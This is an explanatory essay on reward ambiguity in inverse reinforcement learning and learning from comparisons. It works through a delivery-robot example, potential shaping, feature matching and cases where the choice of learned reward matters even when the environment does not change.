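# Does reward ambiguity matter only when deployment differs from training?

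## Rewards, environments and what behaviour reveals about them

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from data. The goal is expressed as a reward function, which gives a number to each step an agent takes. The data are usually demonstrations of a task or a person's comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write the reward function themselves. A reward function for chess is easy to write, since a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives cleaning a table as an example of a task with no obvious reward function.

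Several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind do not narrow them down. Researchers call this reward ambiguity, or partial identifiability. One argument is that the ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes between learning and use, because all the rewards that fit the data then lead to the same behaviour.

### Environments, policies and returns

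An environment consists of the possible states, the actions open to the agent, the transition dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action) and the probability of starting in each state. Adding a reward function R and a discount factor γ gives a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

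A policy says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. An agent that follows a policy traces out a trajectory of states and actions, and the discounted return of that trajectory is

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The starting state, the dynamics and sometimes the policy itself involve chance, so we judge a policy by its expected total reward, which is the average of G over all of these. An optimal policy makes this average as high as possible. The policy order ranks all policies by this average, including the bad ones.

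Suppose a robot delivers parcels inside a building and gets +10 on arrival and −1 for every step. A short route takes two steps, for an undiscounted total of 8, and a long route takes four, for a total of 6, so the optimal policy is to take the short route. It is still optimal with discounting at γ = 0.9, where the short route is worth 7.1 and the long one about 3.9.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

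Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust date the field of inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and note that economists had long been doing something very similar, called dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a team used 110 million trips to infer a reward that represents travellers' route preferences. Recommendations based on that reward improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

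To reason back from behaviour, a learner has to assume something about how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal. People make mistakes, though, and many algorithms assume instead that the demonstrator is noisily optimal, or Boltzmann-rational. Write Q\*(s, a) for the best expected total still available after taking action a in state s. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator then picks action a with probability

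exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in that state and β is a positive number that measures reliability. Every action has some chance, and better actions have a higher one. Someone who steers the delivery robot by hand with β = 1, and who faces 8 one way and 6 the other, takes the short route about 88 times in 100.

A third common model, causal entropy maximisation, assumes that the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus a bonus for choosing more randomly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate it with a traveller who takes a direct train, although a route with several changes would be slightly faster if every connection worked. Real people fit none of these models exactly, but that problem is separate from ambiguity, which remains even when the model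 of the demonstrator is correct.

A noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an optimal one. Suppose each step reduced the robot's reward by 3 instead of 1. The short route would be worth 4 and the long one −2, and an optimal demonstrator would still always take the short route. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take it more than 99 times in 100, up from 88. A learner who knows β can therefore infer the difference in value between the routes from how often the demonstrator takes the long one.

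Comparisons work in much the same way. A labeller looks at two trajectories, or two fragments of trajectories, and says which is better. This is also the kind of data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual model says that the labeller prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability

exp(β G₂) / (exp(β G₁) + exp(β G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns. With β = 1, a labeller who compares the robot's two routes picks the short one 88 times in 100 as well.

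### What the data leave open

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are observationally equivalent when f(R₁) = f(R₂), meaning that they would produce the same data in the training environment. The output of f can be a whole probability distribution, so the definition already allows for unlimited data. A sensible algorithm learns a reward equivalent to the true one, but which one it learns depends on its inductive bias, not on the data.

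The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inverse reinforcement learning "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, however, the ambiguity comes from exactly three sources.

One is potential shaping, which assigns every state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Suppose a doorway halfway along the robot's short route has Φ = 4 and every other state has Φ = 0. At γ = 0.9, shaping adds 3.6 to the reward for the step into the doorway. It subtracts 4 from the reward for the step out, but that step comes one later, so the loss is discounted to 3.6 and the route's total discounted reward is unchanged. The same cancellation happens on every trajectory, up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so shaping doesn't change the optimal policies.

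Another source of ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues introduced as S′-redistribution, arises when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose the robot can call a lift, which is empty half the time and crowded the other half. One reward function gives −1 for calling the lift, whoever is inside. Another gives 0 if the lift comes empty and −2 if it comes crowded. Both average −1, and the robot has to decide before it knows which lift will come, so its decision is the same under either. S′-redistribution covers any change to the rewards of the possible next states that keeps their average the same for each state and action.

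This ambiguity does not appear in papers that let the reward depend only on the state and the action, because such a reward is already averaged over next states. That explains why *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lists only two causes of unidentified rewards, potential shaping and changes at unreachable states. The simpler notation loses nothing in a single environment, but Skalse and Abate warn that a reward and its averaged version are equivalent only under one particular set of transition dynamics.

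The remaining source of ambiguity is that the reward of a step that never occurs can be anything. A step may never occur because the dynamics give its next state probability zero, or because no path from any starting state leads to it. In either case, no amount of data from the training environment can reveal the step's reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to a more general setting that includes continuous states and actions. With the starting distribution and the dynamics fixed, demonstrations identify the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to steps that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy.

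Different kinds of data leave different amounts of ambiguity about the reward. The table gives the results that Skalse and colleagues proved for unlimited data and marks each remaining ambiguity as "open".

| Data | Potential shaping | S′-redistribution | Rewards that stay entirely free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations, Boltzmann-rational | open | open | unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | open, if all starting states get the same value | settled for reachable steps | unreachable steps |
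| Noisy comparisons of fragments | settled | settled for possible steps | impossible steps |

The lift example shows why comparisons do better on S′-redistribution. A labeller who compares a delivery in an empty lift with the same delivery in a crowded one judges the outcomes rather than the gamble between them, so the answers distinguish the two rewards. The last row is rather idealised. It allows every possible comparison, including comparing a single step with no step at all, which is an odd thing to ask of a person, and it relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

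The table omits optimal demonstrators because their behaviour leaves more ambiguity about the reward than its three columns cover. A change to the reward can't be detected from their behaviour if it keeps the same actions optimal in the states they visit and makes no detour out of those states worthwhile. Setting the step cost to 3 instead of 1 was one such change.

### The delivery robot and the wet floor

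The robot example involves two rewards that differ only on steps that never occur. The plain reward is the one described so far (+10 on arrival, −1 per step). The wet-floor reward is the same, except that it also subtracts 5 for crossing a wet floor. During training the floor was always dry.

| | Short route | Long route | Better route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain reward, floor dry | 8 | 6 | short |
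| Wet-floor reward, floor dry | 8 | 6 | short |
| Plain reward, short route wet | 8 | 6 | short |
| Wet-floor reward, short route wet | 3 | 6 | long |

On a dry floor, the two rewards give every route the same total, so they yield the same optimal policy. Under either reward, a noisy demonstrator makes 88 short trips in 100, and a labeller who sees only what happens in training gives the same answers. More dry deliveries, however many, would not help to tell the rewards apart.

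Then someone mops the short corridor, and the choice between the two rewards begins to matter. If the wet-floor reward is the true one and the robot has learned the plain one, it drives through the water and gets 3 instead of 6. If the plain reward is the true one and the robot has learned the wet-floor one, it makes a needless detour and gets 6 instead of 8. Other rewards are possible too, since the wet-floor penalty could be any number, or even a bonus. The long route is better only if the penalty is above 2, and the training data don't show whether it is.

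It would have taken very little to settle this. Had the corridor been wet on even one day in a thousand, unlimited data would have contained plenty of wet days, and on those days a demonstrator with β = 1 would have taken the short route about 5 times in 100 under the wet-floor reward and 88 times under the plain one. The ambiguity depends on wet floors never occurring at all. (With a realistic amount of data, of course, rare can be nearly as bad as never.)

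### Two forms of the question

A deployment shift is any difference between the conditions in which someone learned the reward and those in which the reward, or a policy trained on it, is used. Many shifts don't matter. For example, if the owners repaint the corridor, both rewards still make the short route best. The wet floor is a reward-relevant change, one under which two observationally equivalent rewards make different behaviour best.

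In its strict form, the claim is that if deployment has the same states, actions, dynamics, starting states and discount factor as training, it makes no difference which of the equivalent rewards the learner picked. Skalse and Abate come close to this when they call the ambiguity of the standard demonstrator models "unproblematic" provided the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. The strict claim is mathematical, so it can be proved or refuted without experiments, although it assumes that the demonstrator behaves as modelled.

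The practical question is whether conditions ever stay the same, and the usual reason for learning a reward is that they might not. If the task and environment never changed, copying the demonstrator's policy would often be enough. Villin and colleagues give the standard argument for learning a reward instead, which is that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics it came from, while a reward can in principle transfer, meaning that it can guide behaviour in a different environment.

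Economists estimate preferences for the same purpose. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the tax has varied too little to show how people would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used them to predict what the owners would do under other tax rates. The study needed the inferred preferences because the conditions would change.

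## The argument that ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment

The claim that reward ambiguity does no harm when nothing changes between training and use rests on four premises.

1. The learned reward fits the data, so it is observationally equivalent to the true reward.
2. In this environment, the data settle which policies are optimal. Any two rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies here.
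3. The owner uses the learned reward only to choose a policy for this same environment.
4. The optimiser, meaning the algorithm that searches for a good policy, finds an optimal one.

R\* is the true reward and R′ is the learned one. Both fit the data (premise 1), so they have the same optimal policies (premise 2). The optimiser finds a policy that is optimal under R′ (premise 4), so that policy is also optimal under R\*. The owner does nothing else with R′ (premise 3), so the difference between R′ and R\* cannot matter in any other way. The agent earns the highest possible expected total of true reward, and it would have earned the same with any other reward that fits the data.

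This conclusion is about how well the agent does, which is slightly different from what it does. If two routes tie for best, two optimisers may pick different ones, but they will do equally well.

Premises 3 and 4 concern what people do with the reward and how good their software is, and either can fail even if the environment stays the same. Premise 2 is a mathematical claim that has been proved for some kinds of data.

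### Why potential shaping cancels out

The proof for potential shaping comes from work on reward shaping, the common practice of adding rewards to guide an agent that learns slowly. The added rewards can backfire. Suppose the delivery robot gets a bonus of 5 each time it enters the doorway halfway along the short route. At γ = 0.9, driving in and out of the doorway forever is worth about 16.3, while driving through it and delivering the parcel is worth 12.1, so an optimal policy never delivers the parcel. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

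Potential shaping avoids the problem because the agent pays back on leaving a state whatever it gained by entering. Over the first n steps of a trajectory, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, the same happens between the second and the third, and only the two ends remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero, and Φ(sₙ) cannot grow to make up for it because there are only finitely many states. Over a whole trajectory, then, shaping changes the return by exactly −Φ(s₀). (Terminal states have Φ = 0 by convention, so trajectories that end give the same result.)

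Now write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π, and J′(π) for the same quantity after shaping. Averaging over trajectories gives

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)],

where E[Φ(s₀)] is the average potential of the starting states. This amount does not depend on the policy, so every policy gains or loses equally. The best policies are still the best, and the rest of the policy order stays the same too.

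In the earlier doorway example, the starting point had a potential of zero. If its potential is 2 instead and the doorway's stays at 4, the first step of the short route earns −1 + 3.6 − 2 = 0.6 and the second earns 9 − 4 = 5, for a discounted total of 5.1, which is 2 less than the original 7.1. The long route also drops by 2, from about 3.9 to about 1.9, so the gap between the routes does not change.

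The same cancellation explains why demonstrations cannot reveal shaping. Skalse and colleagues note that shaping lowers Q\*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action available in state s. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choices depend only on the differences between these Q-values, so its behavior does not change. The learner therefore cannot detect the potential, but it does not need to in this environment.

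### The other two sources of ambiguity

S′-redistribution is harmless for a simpler reason. The value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π is

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state and E is the average over next states. The reward enters this formula only through its average, which S′-redistribution leaves alone.

Steps that never occur add nothing to any policy's expected total reward. None of the three sources of ambiguity changes which policies are optimal, so premise 2 holds for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, given unlimited data.

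### Comparing ambiguity with tolerance

A check of this kind works for other data and other uses as well. Skalse and colleagues, who treat a data source as a function f, treat a use of the reward in the same way, as a function g. For example, g might take a reward and return its optimal policies. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for that use if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

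A use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if it does not need to distinguish any two rewards that the data fail to distinguish. This condition is written f ≤ g.

For example, optimal demonstrations don't determine the delivery robot's step cost. An owner who only wants the robot to take the best route doesn't need to know it, but working out what a minute of the robot's time is worth does require the step cost, and the owner would need noisy demonstrations with a known β to infer it.

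The number of rewards that fit is therefore a poor guide to how much the ambiguity matters. Infinitely many may cause no trouble, and just two may be a problem if optimizing them would lead to opposite behavior.

The same comparison ranks sources of data. One learner might see the exact total reward of every trajectory that can occur, and another the exact Q-value of every action. The totals leave some potential shaping undetermined but rule out S′-redistribution for reachable steps, while the Q-values do the reverse. So neither source is better than the other, and Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

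### What optimal and noisy demonstrators settle

An optimal demonstrator settles the optimal policies, provided that the demonstrator sometimes takes every action that ties for best. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for a reward R₂ to fit the behaviour of such a demonstrator, whose true reward is R₁. There has to be some function Ψ that gives each state a value, such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

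for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the best expected total available from state s under R₂. Every optimal action achieves that total, and every other action falls short of it by some amount. Changes that respect this condition are called optimality-preserving, and they leave the size of each shortfall completely open. That is why optimal demonstrations cannot reveal the robot's step cost.

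For an optimal demonstrator, premise 2 is close to a truism. Skalse and Abate concede that the result is "perhaps obvious", since an optimal policy contains enough information to construct an optimal policy. But the condition about ties matters, because premise 2 can fail for a demonstrator who always breaks ties the same way.

Noisy demonstrators reveal more about the reward than optimal ones do, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by a combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A learner that observes the whole policy of a Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy-maximising demonstrator can identify the reward up to the first two of these transformations. Every reward that fits that policy therefore ranks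 all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

Skalse and Abate's corollary makes the same point using STARC metrics, a family of distances between rewards that measure the worst possible loss from optimising one reward when another is the true one. In the training environment, every reward that fits noisy demonstrations is at distance zero from the true reward.

Preserving the order of all policies is useful because real optimisers often stop before they reach the best one. With a known β, the learned and true totals differ by the same constant for every policy, so a policy that falls 0.3 short of the best under the learned reward also falls 0.3 short under the true one. A wrong guess at β still preserves the order. If a learner assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, the learned reward is half as large as it should be, but halving every reward does not change the ranking. Skalse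 and Abate show that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann-rational model that is certain to preserve the order.

The table brings these results together with those for comparisons. It assumes unlimited data and an environment that does not change.

| Data | Do they settle the optimal policies? | Do they settle the whole policy order? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | yes | yes |
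| Demonstrations that maximise causal entropy | yes | yes |
| Optimal demonstrations that include every optimal action | yes | rarely |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories or fragments | yes | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | not always | not always |

Noiseless comparisons do badly because they show only which fragment is better, and an agent facing uncertain outcomes also needs to know how much better it is.

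Skalse and Abate attach two conditions to their corollary. The first, which they call unrealistic, is that the demonstrations come from a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising policy. Premise 1 depends on this condition, because a reward that fits the data only under a wrong model of the demonstrator may not be equivalent to the true one. The second is that nothing shifts after learning. They nevertheless describe the result as "still good news". That seems fair as long as both conditions are stated with it, since they prove that no comparable guarantee holds if the dynamics change.

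### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

Premise 2 is not the only way to reach the conclusion. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee that holds even if the learned reward is wrong about which policies are optimal. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

R\*(s) = w\* · φ(s).

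Here φ(s) is a list of k features, each between 0 and 1, and w\* is the list of their unknown weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. In highway driving, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The weights determine how bad a collision is compared with being in the wrong lane.

The expected total reward of a policy π is then w\* · μ(π), where

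μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

is the list of expected discounted totals of the features. These totals depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights. An observer can estimate the demonstrator's totals, μ_E, from enough demonstrations without knowing what the demonstrator wants.

Suppose a learner finds a policy π whose feature totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. For any list of weights w in the permitted range,

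|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The policy therefore does about as well as the demonstrator under every permitted reward. The true reward is one of them, so the learner does not need to know which one it is.

In the robot's case, suppose one feature counts arrivals and another counts steps, with no discounting. The demonstrator always takes the short route, and the robot has learned to take it on 95 trips in 100. Both arrive once per trip, but the demonstrator averages 2 steps and the robot averages 2.1. Their feature totals differ by 0.1, so the robot's expected total reward is within 0.1 of the demonstrator's under any permitted weights.

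The reward might also include a feature that counts crossings of a wet floor. If the floor is always dry, this feature totals zero for both the robot and the demonstrator, so the unknown wet-floor penalty is multiplied by zero and the guarantee holds whatever the penalty is. Once the floor can be wet, the guarantee no longer holds for every possible penalty.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm still uses rewards, but only to find a policy with the right feature totals. It starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no permitted weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε. The agent can then choose one of the collected policies at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that the average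 feature totals come within ε of the demonstrator's. The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The proof does not require the weights from any round to resemble the true ones.

They tested the algorithm in a simple driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each. In the "nasty" style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced all five styles recognisably, though the match was loose in places. The nasty demonstrator spent about 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy about 32%. The learned weights mostly made sense, with collisions counting against the careful driver and in favour of the nasty one. For a driver who kept to the middle lane and simply ignored other cars, however, the weight on collisions came out slightly positive, as if hitting them were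 mildly desirable. The learned policy still copied that driver's time in the middle lane exactly and had slightly fewer collisions. (The simulator had no true reward to score the policies against, so this was a test of imitation only.)

*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that the guarantee holds only when the learner scales the features the same way the true reward does. If the robot's designer records steps in hundreds, for example, a mismatch of 0.1 in the feature total is ten steps, and the true weight on that feature has to be a hundred times larger to give the same penalty per step. That weight may then lie outside the permitted range, in which case ε no longer limits the loss.

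The choice of scale doesn't matter when a policy matches the demonstrator's feature totals exactly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that such a policy earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator under the unknown true weights. Many different weights can lead to such a policy. Real learners rarely get an exact match, so they still have to choose the scale with care.

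Leaving out a relevant feature is a different problem. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation. This bound is useful if the features miss only small things, but it guarantees little if they omit something important, such as collisions.

Feature matching does not require an optimal demonstrator, but a policy with the same feature totals as a poor demonstrator performs just as poorly under the true reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still presents feature matching as a practical way around reward ambiguity, with a guarantee that the policy will perform comparably to the expert.

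### Does a fixed environment need a learned reward?

A difficult objection to this argument is that copying the demonstrator would often be enough in an unchanging environment, so the conditions that make ambiguity harmless also remove much of the reason for learning a reward.

Abbeel and Ng justify learning a reward by citing the view that it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But their guarantee covers a policy in the environment where the demonstrator acted, and the reward used to find that policy may be wrong. The proof therefore gives no assurance that the reward will work in a different environment.

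One reply is that demonstrators make mistakes, which a learned reward can help to correct. The delivery robot's demonstrator, with β = 1, takes the short route 88 times in 100 and averages about 7.8 points per trip. A learner that copies the demonstrator exactly would average the same, but one that infers the reward and then optimises it would take the short route every time and get 8.

This reply is weaker than it looks if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. Such a demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other in every state, so a learner could get an optimal policy by copying the most frequent action in each state, without inferring a reward.

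Skalse and Abate point out that a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy may take a worse action more often than a better one, because the demonstrator also values having options later. Suppose the robot can go down a corridor for a total reward of 8, or through a lobby with three equally good exits, each giving a total of 7.5. With β = 1 and no discounting, the choice of exits makes the lobby worth 7.5 + ln 3 ≈ 8.6 to the demonstrator, who goes that way about 65% of the time. Copying the most frequent action sends the robot through the lobby every time, for a reward of 7.5. A learner with the right model of the demonstrator would infer that the corridor is better and get 8.

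But the improvement depends on having the right model. A learner who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude from the same 65 trips in 100 that the lobby was the better route.

The other reply is that learning a reward can take far fewer demonstrations than copying the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where every move had a 30% chance of sending the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave a reward to about one region in ten. Their algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in every cell covered by the demonstrations, and moved at random in the others, needed far more.

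The copying learner needs an action for each of 16,384 cells, while the reward has only 64 unknown numbers. Once an algorithm has those numbers, it can work out what to do in cells that the demonstrator never visited.

The comparison somewhat favoured the reward learner, which was given information about how the grid worked and which regions might carry a reward. The copying learner was given neither. Abbeel and Ng also tried copiers that applied one rule of behaviour to each region. These did better than the cell-by-cell copier at first but never reached the demonstrator's performance, since a single rule is too crude for a region of 256 cells. The experiment shows that a reward can describe a task compactly when someone has supplied good features, but not that demonstrations alone contain enough information to fill in the rest.

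Needing fewer demonstrations matters most when a fixed environment contains many situations. Abbeel and Ng observe that a car cannot drive on a highway by replaying a recorded trip, because the traffic is different each time. The way traffic behaves may still be the same on every trip, in which case the environment is fixed in the sense the argument requires. A two-minute demonstration covers only a tiny part of that environment. A learned reward can guide the car through traffic the demonstrator never met, whereas a policy copied directly from the demonstration can handle that traffic only if it generalises from similar situations.

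## Cases where ambiguity matters although nothing has changed

The argument's four premises can fail even when the environment stays fixed. The data may not determine which policies are optimal, the optimiser may not reach the best one, or the owner may also want the reward for something else. In all the cases below, it matters which of the rewards that fit the data the learner picked, even though the data are unlimited, the learner has the right model of the person who supplied them, and deployment matches training exactly.

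### An optimiser that misses the best action

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions, and an optimal demonstrator always takes the first.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First action | 10 | 10 |
| Second action | 9 | 0 |
| Third action | 0 | 9 |

The first action is best under both rewards, so both fit the data, and an optimiser that always finds the best action earns 10 with either. But an optimiser might find it only 90% of the time and otherwise take the next best. If it optimises the true reward, it earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 on average. If it optimises the learned reward, its mistakes land on the third action, whose true reward is 0, so it earns only 9.0 on average. The owner would not notice, because the average under the learned reward is still 9.9.

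Premise 4 has failed, but the optimiser accounts for only a tenth of the loss. With the true reward it would fall short of 10 by 0.1, and using the learned reward adds another 0.9 to the shortfall. A defender therefore can't attribute most of the loss to the optimiser rather than the ambiguity. Nor can the defender call this a change of use, since the owner still wants the best policy for the same environment.

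A better reply is that the extra loss shrinks as the optimiser improves. Here it is 9 times the error rate, so an optimiser that errs 1% of the time loses only 0.09. But the loss has no general limit, because optimal demonstrations don't show how bad the third action is. If that action were worth −1,000, an error rate of 10% would bring the average down to −91.

Optimal behaviour almost never rules this problem out. Skalse and Abate prove (Proposition 49) that, whatever the dynamics and the discount factor, some rewards share all their optimal actions but rank the other policies differently. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions, where a policy is just the probability of taking the better action. Particular demonstrations can still settle the policy order, though Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal. For example, suppose there is one state with three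 actions, and the demonstrator sometimes takes the first and sometimes the second, but never the third. The learner then knows that the first two tie and the third is worse, which is enough to rank every policy.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy order in case the optimiser does not find an optimal policy. In this example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would reveal the order by taking the second action about 27 times in 100 and the third about once in 30,000.

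Even then, an imperfect optimiser may end up with different policies under the two rewards, because potential shaping can change how fast an agent learns. But the shared order guarantees that any policy improvement under the learned reward is also an improvement under the true one.

### A demonstrator who leaves out some of the optimal actions

Suppose the delivery robot's building has two short corridors, north and south. Under one reward both routes are worth 8, and under another the north route is worth 8 and the south route 3. The demonstrator is optimal and always goes north when the two tie, so the demonstrations are the same under either reward. The learner can't tell the rewards apart even if it takes this habit into account. If it picks the reward with the tie and the other one is true, the robot may go south and get 3 instead of 8. Going south is optimal under the learned reward,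 so the loss isn't due to an error in optimisation.

Skalse and Abate show in their Theorem 51 that the same problem arises with every optimal demonstrator who, under at least one reward, leaves out an optimal action. (They ignore how often the demonstrator takes each of the optimal actions, since there is normally no reason for those frequencies to reflect the reward.)

One argument for this starts from a reward under which the demonstrator leaves out some optimal actions. A second reward gives 0 for every action the demonstrator shows and −1 for every other action, so that only the shown actions are optimal. If the demonstrator shows all of them under the second reward too, the two rewards produce the same data but have different optimal actions. If the demonstrator leaves some out, we repeat the construction from the second reward. Each round leaves fewer optimal actions, and the process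 has to end because a demonstrator always shows at least one action in each state.

A learner that doesn't know how the demonstrator breaks ties can't rule out a reward of 0 for everything, because that reward makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. A robot that optimises this reward might never deliver a parcel.

Premise 2 fails here because the data were not good enough. A defender cannot call this a change of use, because the owner wants an optimal policy for the same environment and the optimiser finds one for the learned reward.

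A simple remedy, at least when the demonstrator is optimal, is for the learner to choose a reward under which only the demonstrated actions are optimal. Those actions are also optimal under the true reward, so the robot loses nothing by taking them, even if other actions are equally good. But a robot that takes only the demonstrated actions is more or less copying the demonstrator, so the learned reward adds very little.

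### Comparisons that show order but not strength

Comparisons from a labeller who never makes a mistake can leave the reward more ambiguous than comparisons from a noisy labeller.

Suppose an agent can either have outcome B for certain or take an even gamble between A and C. A, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 under one reward, and 1, 0.1 and 0 under another. The labeller prefers A to B and B to C in both cases, so every comparison comes out the same. The gamble is worth 0.5 under either reward, while B is worth 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The best action is therefore B under the first reward and the gamble under the second, and an agent that learns the wrong reward loses 0.4 in either case.

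Skalse and colleagues work out how large this ambiguity can be when the labeller compares fragments of trajectories. In some environments, the labeller's answers stay the same under any change to the rewards that keeps all the steps in the same order and leaves rewards of zero at zero. Zero has to stay fixed because the labeller can compare a step with no step at all. In other environments, the answers determine everything about the reward except its scale and the rewards of impossible steps.

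If the agent could have two outcomes in a row, asking the labeller to compare B twice with A followed by C would distinguish the rewards. At γ = 0.9, B twice is worth 1.71 under one reward and 0.19 under the other, while A followed by C is worth 1 under both.

Noise in a labeller's choices can also reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. If A is worth 1, a Boltzmann-rational labeller with β = 1 picks A over B about 52 times in 100 when B is worth 0.9, and 71 times when B is worth 0.1. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise do not reveal strength. For example, someone who presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the choice, would pick A over B 90 times in 100 under both rewards.

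The owner could also ask about gambles directly. In this example, it would be enough to ask whether a sure B is better than an even chance of A or C. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless preferences between all gambles over trajectories determine the reward except for its scale, its values on unreachable steps, and potential shaping that gives every starting state the same value. None of these affects how the reward ranks policies in the training environment.

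Premise 2 fails here too. The gamble was part of the training environment all along, so it doesn't count as something new just because nobody asked the labeller about it, and the owner wants only an optimal policy for that environment. The problem does disappear, however, if the outcome of every action is certain. A ranking of whole trajectories is then enough to identify the best one from each starting state, and the agent can follow it.

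### Adding a penalty to the learned reward

Multiplying the delivery robot's reward by ten does not change how it ranks policies, and optimal demonstrations cannot distinguish the two rewards. Then people who work along the short corridor complain about the noise, and the owner adds a fixed penalty of 5 for taking that corridor.

| | Short route | Long route | Better route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
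| Original reward | 8 | 6 | short |
| Ten times the reward | 80 | 60 | short |
| Original reward, with penalty | 3 | 6 | long |
| Ten times the reward, with penalty | 75 | 60 | short |

An advantage of 20 points outweighs the penalty, but an advantage of 2 does not. The building and the robot are the same as before, but premise 3 fails because the owner no longer optimises the learned reward alone. It seems fair to call this a change of use, since the robot now has a goal that the demonstrator never had.

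Of the ambiguities that preserve the order of policies, only scale causes this problem. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution don't change the differences between the policies' total rewards, with or without a penalty. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with a known β are therefore enough to avoid the problem, because they determine the scale.

A wrong β didn't affect the order of the policies, but it can now lead to the wrong choice. Assuming β = 2 instead of 1 halves the learned reward, so the short route's advantage shrinks from 2 to 1. A penalty of 1.5 on the short route would then make the robot take the long route, although the short one is still better by 0.5.

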